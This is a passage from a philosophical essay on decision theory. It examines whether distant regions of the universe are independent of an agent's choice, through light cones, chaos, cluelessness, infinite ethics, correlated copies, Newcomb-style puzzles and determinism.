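The simplest way the independence assumption can fail is if the act changes the region. The first check is whether any of the region lies in the act's future light cone, because under relativity the act can't influence anything outside it.

### What light can and cannot reach

For an act performed today, this check divides the world into four parts.

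| Part of the world | Example | Can the act influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| The past | Yesterday's weather | No |
| Events too soon for light to arrive | The Sun during the next eight minutes | No |
| Places beyond the cosmic event horizon | A galaxy now 20 billion light years away | No, however long we wait |
| The future light cone | Earth tomorrow | Yes |

A place can move from the second row to the fourth over time. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so an act today can't affect anything there for about 2.5 million years, but it can after that.

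The third row exists because space is expanding. The distance to a faraway galaxy grows while a signal travels toward it, and if the expansion keeps accelerating, some of these distances will grow too fast for the signal ever to arrive. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now will never reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and Ord calls the space inside it the affectable universe. The observable universe is larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The ratio of the two volumes is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 0.045, so we can still affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe.

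That share keeps shrinking. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut everything else off from our Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. His figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. He warns that some evidence casts doubt on the model and that the limits may not hold if it is wrong.

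For a causal decision theorist, only the last row of the table can differ between acts. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson therefore compares only possible worlds that match everywhere outside the agent's causal future. He concedes that an evidential decision theorist may want a wider comparison to account for correlations like the one in Newcomb's problem.

### How little it takes to disturb a region

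An act could influence anything in its future light cone, and it probably does influence much of it, because gravity has unlimited range and nothing blocks it. In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel imagined someone moving a gram of matter by one centimetre on Sirius, a star nearly nine light years away. The move would change the gravitational pull on air molecules on Earth by a minuscule amount, but Borel concluded that well within a second of the change arriving, the molecules would be following completely different paths.

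A rough calculation shows why. The altered pull differs slightly between neighbouring molecules, which turns the direction of a rebound by about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ radians. An air molecule travels a few hundred times its own radius between collisions, so a small error in its direction becomes a larger error in where it strikes the next molecule. Each collision multiplies the error by a few hundred. If the factor is 300, the error has grown by a factor of 300⁴⁰, or about 10⁹⁹, after 40 collisions, and one more collision sends the molecule in a completely different direction. Air molecules collide several billion times a second, so this takes about a hundred-millionth of a second.

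The physicist Michael Berry made the example more extreme by replacing the gram with a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. The initial error is now nearer 10⁻¹³⁷, and the same arithmetic gives about 55 collisions. Making the disturbance 10³⁷ times weaker has bought only 15 more collisions. (Influence in Berry's example runs only from there to here. Matter at that distance is now far beyond Ord's horizon, so nothing we do today will disturb it.)

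This is exponential growth. A difference of size d becomes d × 2ⁿ after n doublings, so a difference a thousand times smaller needs only ten extra doublings to reach the same size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on a weather model with starting the intensive study of such behaviour, which physicists call chaos.

In a talk on chaos and infinite value, Wilkinson gives an example on a much longer timescale. If an agent saves someone's life, that person goes on moving around on Earth. These movements change the other planets' pull on Earth by at most as much as adding six milligrams to Earth's mass would. Wilkinson puts the resulting change in Earth's position at about a metre after 170 million years and a billion kilometres after 300 million. A billion kilometres is 10¹² metres, or about 2⁴⁰ metres, so the difference doubles about 40 times in 130 million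 years, or once every 3.25 million years. Halfway through that period, after 20 doublings, it is about 1,000 kilometres.

The last figure cannot be exactly right if Earth stays in its present orbit, which is about 300 million kilometres across, so the doubling would have to stop a little earlier. By then Earth could be anywhere on its orbit, which is enough for the argument.

These calculations assume that objects have exact positions, but in quantum theory no molecule has a position exact to a hundred decimal places. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, explains that an isolated quantum system cannot be chaotic even if its classical counterpart would be. Chaos appears in the world because real systems are not isolated. So the 40 collisions show how fast classical differences grow, but we should not take them as the history of particular molecules.

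### A different state with the same expected value

If chaos spreads differences this easily, the independence assumption is strictly false for almost any region that stays inside the future light cone for long enough. But an agent comparing two acts by expected value can rely on a weaker condition, that the region has the same expected value under each act. For example, suppose someone coughs near a lottery machine and the disturbed air changes which balls come out. The draw is not independent of the cough, but a ticket holder's chance of winning is the same as before, and so is the ticket's expected value.

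The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that chaotic effects leave us clueless about which acts have better consequences. Greaves's *Cluelessness* illustrates the worry with a person who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people are going to conceive a child that evening, and the delay means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady, and some of it will matter far more than whether she got across.

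G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that distant effects fade, and Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. The example of the children makes this implausible, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation.

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 10 units and has a million unforeseeable effects of one unit each. Those effects will typically add up to several hundred units in one direction or the other. The probability that helping turns out better overall is then about 50.4%, and it gets closer to 50% as the number of effects increases.

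But the expected value of helping is still 10 units higher. Greaves points out that for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If an effect is worth v, and the agent thinks it equally likely to follow from either act, it contributes ½v − ½v = 0 to the difference in expected value. The agent can therefore say which act has the higher expected value, despite being clueless about which will turn out better.

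Lenman objects that this reply needs the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. In its general form the principle contradicts itself. If we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, we could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or 1/n by listing n colours. Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks it would be an overreaction to abandon all reasoning of this kind, which we use for coin tosses and in interpreting medical trials. The two stories about the dictator differ only in which act comes first in the chain, and nobody has to choose between rival ways of dividing up the possibilities. This seems right to me, but only for effects about which the agent has no evidence.

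Other effects lack this symmetry. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving a child's life affects the future size of the population, both through the child's descendants and by influencing how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Aid from outsiders may also make governments less inclined to provide health care themselves. Greaves calls this *complex* cluelessness. The agent has some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be better and others to expect them to be worse, and does not know how to weigh them. Because the reasons on each side differ, symmetry does not justify setting the probabilities equal.

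Suppose, for illustration, that the direct benefit of a donation is worth 1 and its effects through population are worth either +5 or −5. If p is the probability that those effects are good, the expected value of donating is 1 + 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 4, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.4. Now suppose the evidence doesn't support any single value of p, only the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of donating then runs from −1 to 3. Greaves considers several rules for choosing in this situation. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability the agent leaves open, so it permits both donating and keeping the money. A stricter rule forbids an act if an alternative is better on any of those probabilities, so it forbids both.

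Yim replies in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even if the boundary is blurred, an agent can usefully ask whether there is evidence that a particular effect is more likely under one act than under the other. If there is, Greaves counts the effect as foreseeable when calculating expected value, however improbable it is. An agent with such evidence about a region cannot safely assume that the region's expected value is the same under both acts.

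### When the difference has no value

Symmetry makes the expected difference zero only if that difference has an average. Some distributions are symmetrical about zero but have no average, such as the Cauchy distribution. In it, the probability of values near x falls off as 1/x², so they contribute roughly 1/x to the average. These contributions add up to infinity on the positive side and minus infinity on the negative side, which leaves the average undefined. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this sort for the value of humanity's future.

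If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy lives, its total value is infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. Nick Bostrom observes in *Infinite Ethics* that adding a finite amount to an infinite quantity leaves it unchanged, so saving a life would seem not to improve the world. The natural fix is to add up the differences between two outcomes instead of comparing their totals. If saving five people instead of one changed nothing else, the differences would come to four lives, and the rest of the universe would not affect the sum.

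Chaos undermines this repair. In *How Not to Calculate Utilities in an Infinite Universe* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that on some plausible cosmological assumptions every action has infinitely many good and bad effects. A raised hand deflects photons, which disturb other particles, which deflect more photons, and the process never ends. The list of differences is then infinite too. If it runs +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Reordering the same gains and losses so that two gains come before each loss makes the total grow without limit.

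Wilkinson shows in his talk that all acts can be equally good if we ignore the order on the grounds that it should not matter where or when anyone lives. Suppose the value of an outcome depends only on how many people have lives at each level of value. In a chaotic, infinite future, there will be infinitely many people at every level whichever act the agent chooses. Saving five people is then no better than saving one.

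A weaker kind of impartiality lets us look at how the same person fares in two outcomes, so long as we ignore who and where the person is. Wilkinson combines it with the Pareto principle, on which making some people better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. He then adapts an argument from Amanda Askell:

1. Let World 1 and World 2 be the outcomes of two acts. Make some people in World 2 worse off to get World 3, and some people in World 1 better off to get World 4.
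2. By Pareto, World 2 is better than World 3, and World 4 is better than World 1.
3. Because there are infinitely many people at each level, we can choose whom to change so that Worlds 3 and 4, taken as a pair, have the same numbers of people at each combination of levels as Worlds 1 and 2.
4. Suppose World 1 is at least as good as World 2. Impartiality then requires World 3 to be at least as good as World 4.
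5. So World 1 is at least as good as World 2, which is better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 4, which is better than World 1. World 1 would have to be better than itself.

Supposing that World 2 is at least as good leads to a similar contradiction. Neither world is better, and they are not equally good, so they are incomparable. The agent has no reason to prefer one act to the other.

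Wilkinson's solution is to let the ranking depend on where value lies in space and time. Economists often do this by giving less weight to later lives, but he rejects that as unfair to later generations. Another rule adds up the differences in value between two outcomes in order of time and prefers the outcome that eventually stays ahead. With chaotic effects, the running total is a random walk of a simple kind that returns to zero infinitely often, so neither outcome stays ahead.

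A third approach, expansionism, starts from a point in spacetime and adds up value within a growing sphere. It gives sensible answers in some infinite cases. For example, it ranks a world with happy lives at every time above one with happy lives at a single moment, although both totals are infinite. But under relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about how remote in time an event is, and so about which events the sphere should include first. Wilkinson argues in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that a modified method can avoid this problem.

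To deal with chaos as well, he proposes measuring the area between the running total and zero. An outcome that is far ahead most of the time would win even if it sometimes fell behind. According to the talk, the area for a chaotic walk is guaranteed to go to plus or minus infinity, so one outcome always wins. That guarantee does not hold for the simplest model, in which steps are independent and equally likely to go up or down by the same amount. Reordering a finite number of steps changes the area by only a fixed amount, so it cannot affect whether the area goes to plus infinity. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability that the area goes to plus infinity is therefore either 0 or 1. It cannot be 1, because at late times the area is about as likely to be negative as positive. The same argument rules out minus infinity, so the rule does not pick a winner. A successful rule would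 need a different model of chaotic effects or some further way to choose between the outcomes. Wilkinson's paper on the problem, *Chaos, add infinitum*, claims a solution, but one with "some peculiar implications about how aggregation works".

*Evaluating the Infinite*, by Toby Ord, instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many different sizes. Adding one to an infinite hyperreal makes it larger, so a finite improvement increases the total even when the total is infinite.

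The problem may also not arise. Wilkinson notes that under the inflationary theory of cosmology, space as a whole may be infinite while only a finite volume lies in our causal future. We might then be physically unable to change infinitely many places, and a causal decision theorist could ignore the infinite remainder. In Nautilus, Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes likewise distinguish whether infinitely many galaxies exist alongside ours from whether infinitely many lie in our reachable future. A limit on distance alone would not settle the second question, because a finite region that lasts for ever could contain infinitely many events.

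Michelle Hutchinson, responding to Wilkinson's talk, suggested that someone unsure whether the world is infinite might act as though it were finite, since the consequences clearly favour one act over another only in a finite world. This policy is sensible, but expected value theory does not imply it, because an average that gives any weight to an undefined value is itself undefined. The agent therefore needs a separate reason to leave out the infinite possibilities.

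## Checking for predictors, copies and counterfactual branches

A region can depend probabilistically on an act that has no influence on it if the two share a common cause. Checking light cones won't reveal this dependence, because the common cause lies in the past of both. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is one example, and copies of the agent are a clearer one.

### Two copies of one program

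Suppose someone copies a deterministic computer program, whose output depends only on its code and inputs, and runs the two copies very far apart. Both get the same inputs, which show a room with a whiteboard and offer a choice. Each copy aims to get as much money as possible for itself, and can either send $1,000,000 to the other or keep $1,000. Light from one copy cannot reach the other before both have chosen.

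Both copies write the same thing on their whiteboards. If one tried to make the boards differ, it would fail, because the other would try the same method. Tossing a coin would help only if the two coins could land differently, and then the copies' inputs would no longer be identical. So either both copies send the million or both keep the thousand.

Some opponents of causal decision theory say that each copy therefore controls what the other does, in the sense that settling its own act also settles the other's. They don't claim that a signal passes between the copies or that the word on the distant board changes. There is a single fact about what this program outputs given these inputs, and each copy chooses by working out that fact.

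A causal theorist denies that this is control. Two calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8, but neither controls the other's display. Similarly, the shared code causes both choices, but neither choice influences the other. If the distant choice is held fixed, a copy is $1,000 better off keeping the money. For example, if it thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will send the million, keeping has an expected value of $11,000 and sending has one of $10,000.

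These are strange numbers to act on, because a copy that sends the million knows that it will receive a million. The causal theorist can answer that the numbers only compare two acts in a fixed world and aren't forecasts. But the comparison includes situations where one copy sends and the other keeps, which cannot happen. This makes the copies a harder case for the causal rule than a fallible predictor, who might be wrong about anyone.

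Inexact copies can also make correlated choices. Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that two near-copies would very probably still choose alike if one had forgotten a childhood memory or read the instructions in a different font. The correlation weakens as the differences begin to affect their reasoning. It can also be limited to a single decision. Two strangers who do the same short calculation may make the same move in a simple game, even though neither could guess what the other would draw on a whiteboard.

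### A prisoner's dilemma between similar agents

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Here are the values for the agent choosing the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that both act alike, whichever act the agent chooses. Under the evidential rule, cooperating is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p, and defecting is worth 1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is greater than 2/3. At p = 0.6, defecting is worth 2.2 and cooperating 1.8. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3.

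The causal rule uses the same probability q that the other agent cooperates for both acts. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more for every q, even if the other agent is an exact copy.

An agent can easily overestimate p by basing it on how often people act alike. Suppose 90% of people cooperate, each independently of everyone else. Any two of them act alike 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), well above 2/3. But someone who defects has a 90% chance of meeting a cooperator, so under the evidential rule defecting is better, with an expected payoff of 3.7 against 2.7 for cooperating.

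The evidential rule's recommendation depends on d, how much the agent's own choice changes the probability that the other agent cooperates. If the other agent cooperates with probability a when she cooperates and b when she defects, then d = a − b. Cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 3b + 1, so the rule recommends cooperating when d exceeds 1/3. If the other agent's choice is probabilistically independent of hers, d is zero.

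Information can reduce d to almost zero. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a player in a game with 19 others is about to post her answer when a postal worker tells her that 18 of them are expected to defect. The postal workers have become nearly perfect at forecasting replies, so her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about the others' choices, and the evidential rule recommends defecting. The forecasts come true because the other players hear similar forecasts and reason the same way.

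### Cooperation across a very large universe

The postal worker's game is based on one that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. He used "superrationality" to mean cooperating on the grounds that similar reasoners will reach the same answer. In Oesterheld's version, each of 20 players either cooperates, which gives each of the other 19 players $2, or defects, which gives the defector $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. By the evidential rule, cooperating is better when 38d is greater than 5, so d needs to exceed only about 0.13. The required correlation falls as the number of players grows, and with 1,001 players the threshold would be 0.0025.

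Oesterheld applies this to the universe as a whole, which may be vast or even infinite. If so, it probably contains a great many agents who face choices like ours and are too far away for us to influence, but who can still care about what happens here. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or help create a society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value these. One of those agents may have the opposite opportunity, in a world full of art where suffering would be easy to relieve. If their choices are correlated, each has an evidential reason to do what the other values.

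Even weak correlations can matter. Oesterheld assumes for illustration that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us. If that leaves a billion who do, and our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we should expect 10 million more to cooperate. He distinguishes this from betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because some of the correlations almost certainly exist, just as a box of a million balls almost certainly contains some blue ones if each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The comparison fails if the correlations either all hold or all fail, for example because distant minds might all reason quite differently from us.

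A causal decision theorist can ignore all this, since the distant agents' choices are the same whichever act she chooses. An evidential decision theorist has to estimate d, and nobody knows how to do that for strangers. Oesterheld grants that the general principles are hard to specify, but he offers one restriction. If someone does something only for a particular reason, the act is no evidence about agents who don't share that reason. Cooperating because of his argument is therefore evidence only about agents who accept something like it.

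The correlation might even be negative, so that our cooperating would be evidence that others defect. Oesterheld finds this implausible, because learning that one agent had cooperated would normally raise our estimate of how many do. He also shows that negative correlation is limited in a large group. If B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then A and C always act alike. For n agents, the average covariance between pairs cannot be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), while it can be as high as 1/4. If every agent is as likely to cooperate as not, then one agent's cooperating can, on average across the group, be evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among the others, but of up to n − 1 more.

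This settles less than it seems to, because d could be positive but far too small to matter. With a billion agents, a d of 10⁻² means 10 million extra cooperators, and a d of 10⁻¹² means a thousandth of one. We have no observations of distant agents that we could use to judge which value is closer to the truth. Later researchers call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where some of the work took place, does not count it among its current research priorities, according to its *Overview*.

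### Knowing one's own motives

Using correlations in this way seems to commit evidential decision theorists to bad medical advice. Fred, the smoker in the earlier example, knows that a harmful gene occurs in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, and that smoking itself is harmless. The evidential rule appeared to imply that he should quit. According to the tickle defence, those percentages stop applying to him once he knows why he wants to smoke.

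Suppose the gene affects smoking only by producing a craving. In a group of 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers, the numbers might be as follows:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With the craving | 800, of whom 200 have the gene | 80, of whom 20 have the gene |
| Without the craving | 200, none with the gene | 920, none with the gene |

Overall, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers still have the gene, but among people with the craving, 25% of both groups have it. Once Fred notices his craving, his probability of having the gene is 25% whether he smokes or not. If everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does, smoking is worth 0.25 × (−99) + 0.75 × 1 = −24 and abstaining is worth −25. The evidential rule now favors smoking by 1, the same margin as the causal rule. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain to someone who knows the sprinkler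 has been on.

Ellery Eells turned this into a general argument, which *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) sets out. Any hidden common cause can affect an act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who is fully aware of these already has all the evidence about the common cause that the act could provide.

Full awareness is a strong assumption. A gene might change how much Fred values smoking without his being able to tell, and he would still act on those values. His smoking would then be evidence about whether he has the gene, so under the evidential rule he would again have to avoid a harmless pleasure.

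Eells applied the defence to Newcomb's problem and concluded that the agent should take both boxes, because once she knows her own motives, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Many evidential decision theorists would dislike this conclusion. Anyone who favours the evidential rule because it recommends taking one box needs to explain why the defence works for genes but not for predictors.

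The case of two copies suggests such a reason. Each copy may know its own beliefs and desires perfectly, and know that the other has the same ones, but not yet have worked out which act they lead to. When either copy finishes that calculation, it learns what both will do. The same should hold for a predictor who runs the calculation in advance, though this is less clear for a predictor who only looks at the agent's genes.

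### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades, and he still thinks that purely evidential relations should not guide a choice. He now argues that a causal decision theorist can take one box. His argument separates the decision, a state of the agent's mind, from the act that follows it.

He begins with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink. If she foresees this, it seems she cannot form the intention.

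Spohn answers that she should decide before midnight to drink, and that deciding includes refusing to reconsider. Her decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. It is the right decision because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Every cause here comes before its effect. If we leave the decision out of the diagram and draw only the act and the reading, the two remain linked, and drinking at noon can seem to influence the scanner the night before.

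Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent's decision influences both the predictor's forecast and her later act, then deciding to take one box helps to put the million in the opaque box. In Eells's diagram, an unknown earlier factor influences both the forecast and the decision, and Spohn agrees that she should then take both boxes. Similarly, he would let people smoke if a gene caused both the desire to smoke and cancer, but not if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, because a rational person would then avoid having the desire.

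The difficulty is that the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and the weakness is serious, because nothing she decides now can give her a commitment she lacked when the boxes were filled. The reply shows which commitment would have been good to have, but two-boxers already accept that.

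Timing matters for copies too. Oesterheld considers an agent who learns that someone will copy her tonight and that she will play against the copies tomorrow. If she is a causal decision theorist, she should commit to cooperating before she is copied, because her commitment will influence every copy. But no commitment can influence strangers elsewhere in the universe. Oesterheld lists Spohn's theory among those that recommend cooperating with similar agents even without such influence. Spohn's diagrams alone do not support this, because a stranger's choice is not an effect of the agent's decision.

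### Branches that did not happen

Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle designed to challenge the assumption that an agent's choice is independent of branches of history that did not happen. The assumption seems safest for these branches, because nothing can influence them and no act gives the agent evidence about them. For example, what a physicist would have seen had she measured a particle differently belongs to such a branch.

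A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 after tails. She knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

Under both the causal and the evidential rule, she should refuse, because paying costs $100 and the $10,000 was available only in a branch that she now knows did not happen. But before the toss, with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. With a predictor of accuracy r, the policy of paying is worth $5,000r − $50 and the policy of refusing is worth $5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r exceeds 0.505, which is barely above chance.

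The agent can treat the heads branch as independent of her choice if she is choosing only an act now, but not if she is choosing a policy for both branches, because what she gets after heads depends on her policy for tails.

Derek Parfit's example of a stranded hitchhiker makes the case for policies more intuitive. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take her out of the desert only if he expects her to pay him once she is safe. In the city she has nothing to gain by paying, but people who would refuse rarely reach the city. Critics object that paying in the city, or after the coin lands tails, violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring her should take the best one.

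Thinking about policies can also save money. Suppose a perfect predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. When the letter comes, under the evidential rule she should pay, since people who get the letter and pay never have termites. Knowing her own motives does not remove this correlation, which comes from the rule for sending letters. But being willing to pay does not make termites less likely, only letters more likely. If 1% of houses have termites, owners who would pay lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and owners who would refuse lose $10,000.

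### Choosing a policy or an algorithm's output

Several newer rules change what the agent is choosing between. Under timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, she chooses as if she were settling the output of the algorithm that she and any copies run. Under updateless decision theory, she follows the policy she would have committed to before making her observations. Under functional decision theory, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, she considers, for each act, what would be true if the theory recommended it in her situation.

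| Rule | What the agent evaluates | Cooperate with an exact copy? | Pay after tails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An act, by what it influences | No | No |
| Evidential | An act, by what it indicates | Yes | No |
| Timeless | An algorithm's output, given what she has observed | Yes | No |
| Updateless | A policy, judged from before her observations | Yes | Yes |
| Functional | What the theory recommends in this situation | Yes | Yes |

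An updateless agent still reacts to what she learns. Oesterheld gives the example of biting into an apple that tastes foul. Anyone would have committed in advance to throwing such an apple away, so an updateless agent throws it away. It is harder to decide how much of her knowledge she should set aside when judging a policy. In one version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin and asks for money if the digit is odd. To see the value of paying, the agent has to imagine not knowing an arithmetical fact, even though the digit could not have been even.

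Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the functional rule with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The agent can see the million, so she knows that taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more. The functional rule still recommends taking only the box with the million, because if it recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left that box empty. The recommendation depends on this counterfactual even though she can see that the box is full.

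Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory for a philosophy journal, thinks such recommendations are insane. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. Under the functional rule, she should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz objects that she is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

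A commenter on Schwarz's article argues that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who would refuse receives the threat, so the case in which refusing leads to ruin is impossible. If the blackmailer is only very reliable, the commenter adds, the case is rare, and functional decision theorists still do better on average. Schwarz replies that he meant the imperfect version. He grants that selfish people who follow the functional rule often do better across a population. He instead judges a rule by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and accepts that he cannot prove this is the right test.

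Another defender argues that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that her decision determines whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz says he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz also describes a case where functional decision theory seems to do badly even by its defenders' standard. Someone knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. The commenter objects that the same reasoning must apply to his grandfather and so on back, and that it fails at the first ancestor. This objection works only if every generation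 is certain to have followed the theory, but Schwarz's case requires only that the father probably did.

Schwarz also thinks an agent could get most of the benefits without a new theory, by having different goals. Under the causal rule, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and someone who cares about her copy as much as herself will cooperate with the copy.

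His technical objection matters most for judging whether a distant region is independent of a choice. If functional decision theory recommends one box, then "functional decision theory recommends both boxes" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would be true under such a supposition. This matters little for exact copies, since they always give the same output. But a stranger in a distant galaxy runs a somewhat different algorithm, and the theory doesn't yet have a rule for how much of the stranger's behaviour to change when we suppose a different output for our own.

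## Checking what determinism implies about a different choice

People treat the distant past as fixed more confidently than almost anything else, because nothing an agent does now can influence it. But if determinism is true, a different act today would have required a different past or different laws. This raises a doubt about treating the past as fixed, even without predictors, copies or backward influence.

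### One extra blink

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the problem with a trivial act. Suppose that determinism is true and that someone did not blink at noon. The following claims about what would have happened if she had blinked all seem reasonable, until the last:

1. The state of the world in the distant past would have been exactly the same.
2. The laws of nature would still have been true.
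3. Anything that follows from facts that would still have held would also have held.
4. Given determinism, it follows from the past state and the laws that she did not blink at noon.
5. So if she had blinked at noon, she would not have blinked at noon.

These claims use the ordinary, non-backtracking reading of "would have". (On a backtracking reading, hardly anyone would accept the first claim.)

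Dorr argues against accepting the conclusion and saying that determinism leaves no sensible answers about what would have happened. We easily answer such questions for simple deterministic systems. Given a row of dominoes, for example, we can work out whether a bell would ring if the third one fell. The principle in step 3 has exceptions, but they involve impossible suppositions ("if I were a poached egg") or infinitely many facts. Neither applies here, since blinking is possible and the argument can treat the past as one fact and the laws as another. The remaining options are to deny either that the past would have been the same or that the laws would have held.

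### A small miracle or a slightly different past

On Lewis's account, if she had blinked, history would have diverged from its actual course at most a few seconds before noon. A neuron that did not actually fire might then have fired, breaking the actual laws, and everything afterwards would have followed those laws. Calling this a miracle can mislead, because the event breaks our laws but not the slightly different laws of the imagined world, which allow it.

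Lewis rejected the alternative of keeping the laws because small differences tend to grow into large ones. If the laws held throughout, the past would have to differ all the way back, and he saw no guarantee that the differences would stay small. Large differences would undermine everyday judgments such as "if John had forgotten breakfast today, it would have been the first time in months", which depend on the last few months being as they actually were.

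Dorr keeps the laws and accepts that the past would have been different, but he uses the same growth of small differences to argue that it would have differed only microscopically. In the deterministic theories that physicists take seriously, a small enough change to the initial state of the world produces a history that stays as close to the actual one as we like, for as long as we like. Because of chaos, the two histories can then diverge quickly. Suppose that differences double every second. A difference big enough to decide whether a neuron fires could have been about a trillionth of that size 40 seconds earlier, and a trillionth of a trillionth 40 seconds before that.

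Most small changes to the present don't have such a tidy past, because the laws of classical mechanics work equally well in reverse and differences usually grow in that direction too. Dorr therefore needs some lawful histories to stay close to ours until the right moment and then diverge. He relies on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, once we know the world's present large-scale state, knowing its large-scale past adds almost nothing to what we can predict about its large-scale future. Nobody has proved this even for a simple model, but physicists assume it when they derive equations for the behaviour of gases, and many of those equations are extremely accurate. If the conjecture is true, some lawful histories match ours in every large-scale respect until now and then diverge, whether in a small way, such as someone blinking, or in a far less probable one, such as puffs of air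 typing out *Hamlet* on a keyboard.

Some suppositions require a bigger change to the past than others. If a large comet had hit Washington yesterday, its path would have been different for weeks or perhaps years before then. A different human choice requires a smaller change, because whether a neuron fires can depend on very small differences.

Both accounts preserve most everyday judgments, so Dorr looks for cases where they disagree. In one, Frank has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, which is in fact true, and nobody gives him a glass of water at a debate. Lewis's account implies that if someone had given him one, the law would have been broken and Frank's whole career would have been devoted to a mistake, which is hard to believe.

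The matching case against Dorr is much stranger. Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there is no glass of water on her lectern today. On Dorr's account, if there had been a glass there, her career would have been a mistake. This is easier to accept, since her claim was about that very lectern. Nobody could devote a career to the relevant facts about the early universe in the language of physics, because stating them would take a huge number of measurements and decimal places. Laws, by contrast, can be simple enough to believe in and care about. I think this makes Dorr's argument about Frank the stronger one, although McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, replies that holding the laws fixed in this conversation does not commit us to doing so in every other.

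### What would have been different, and where

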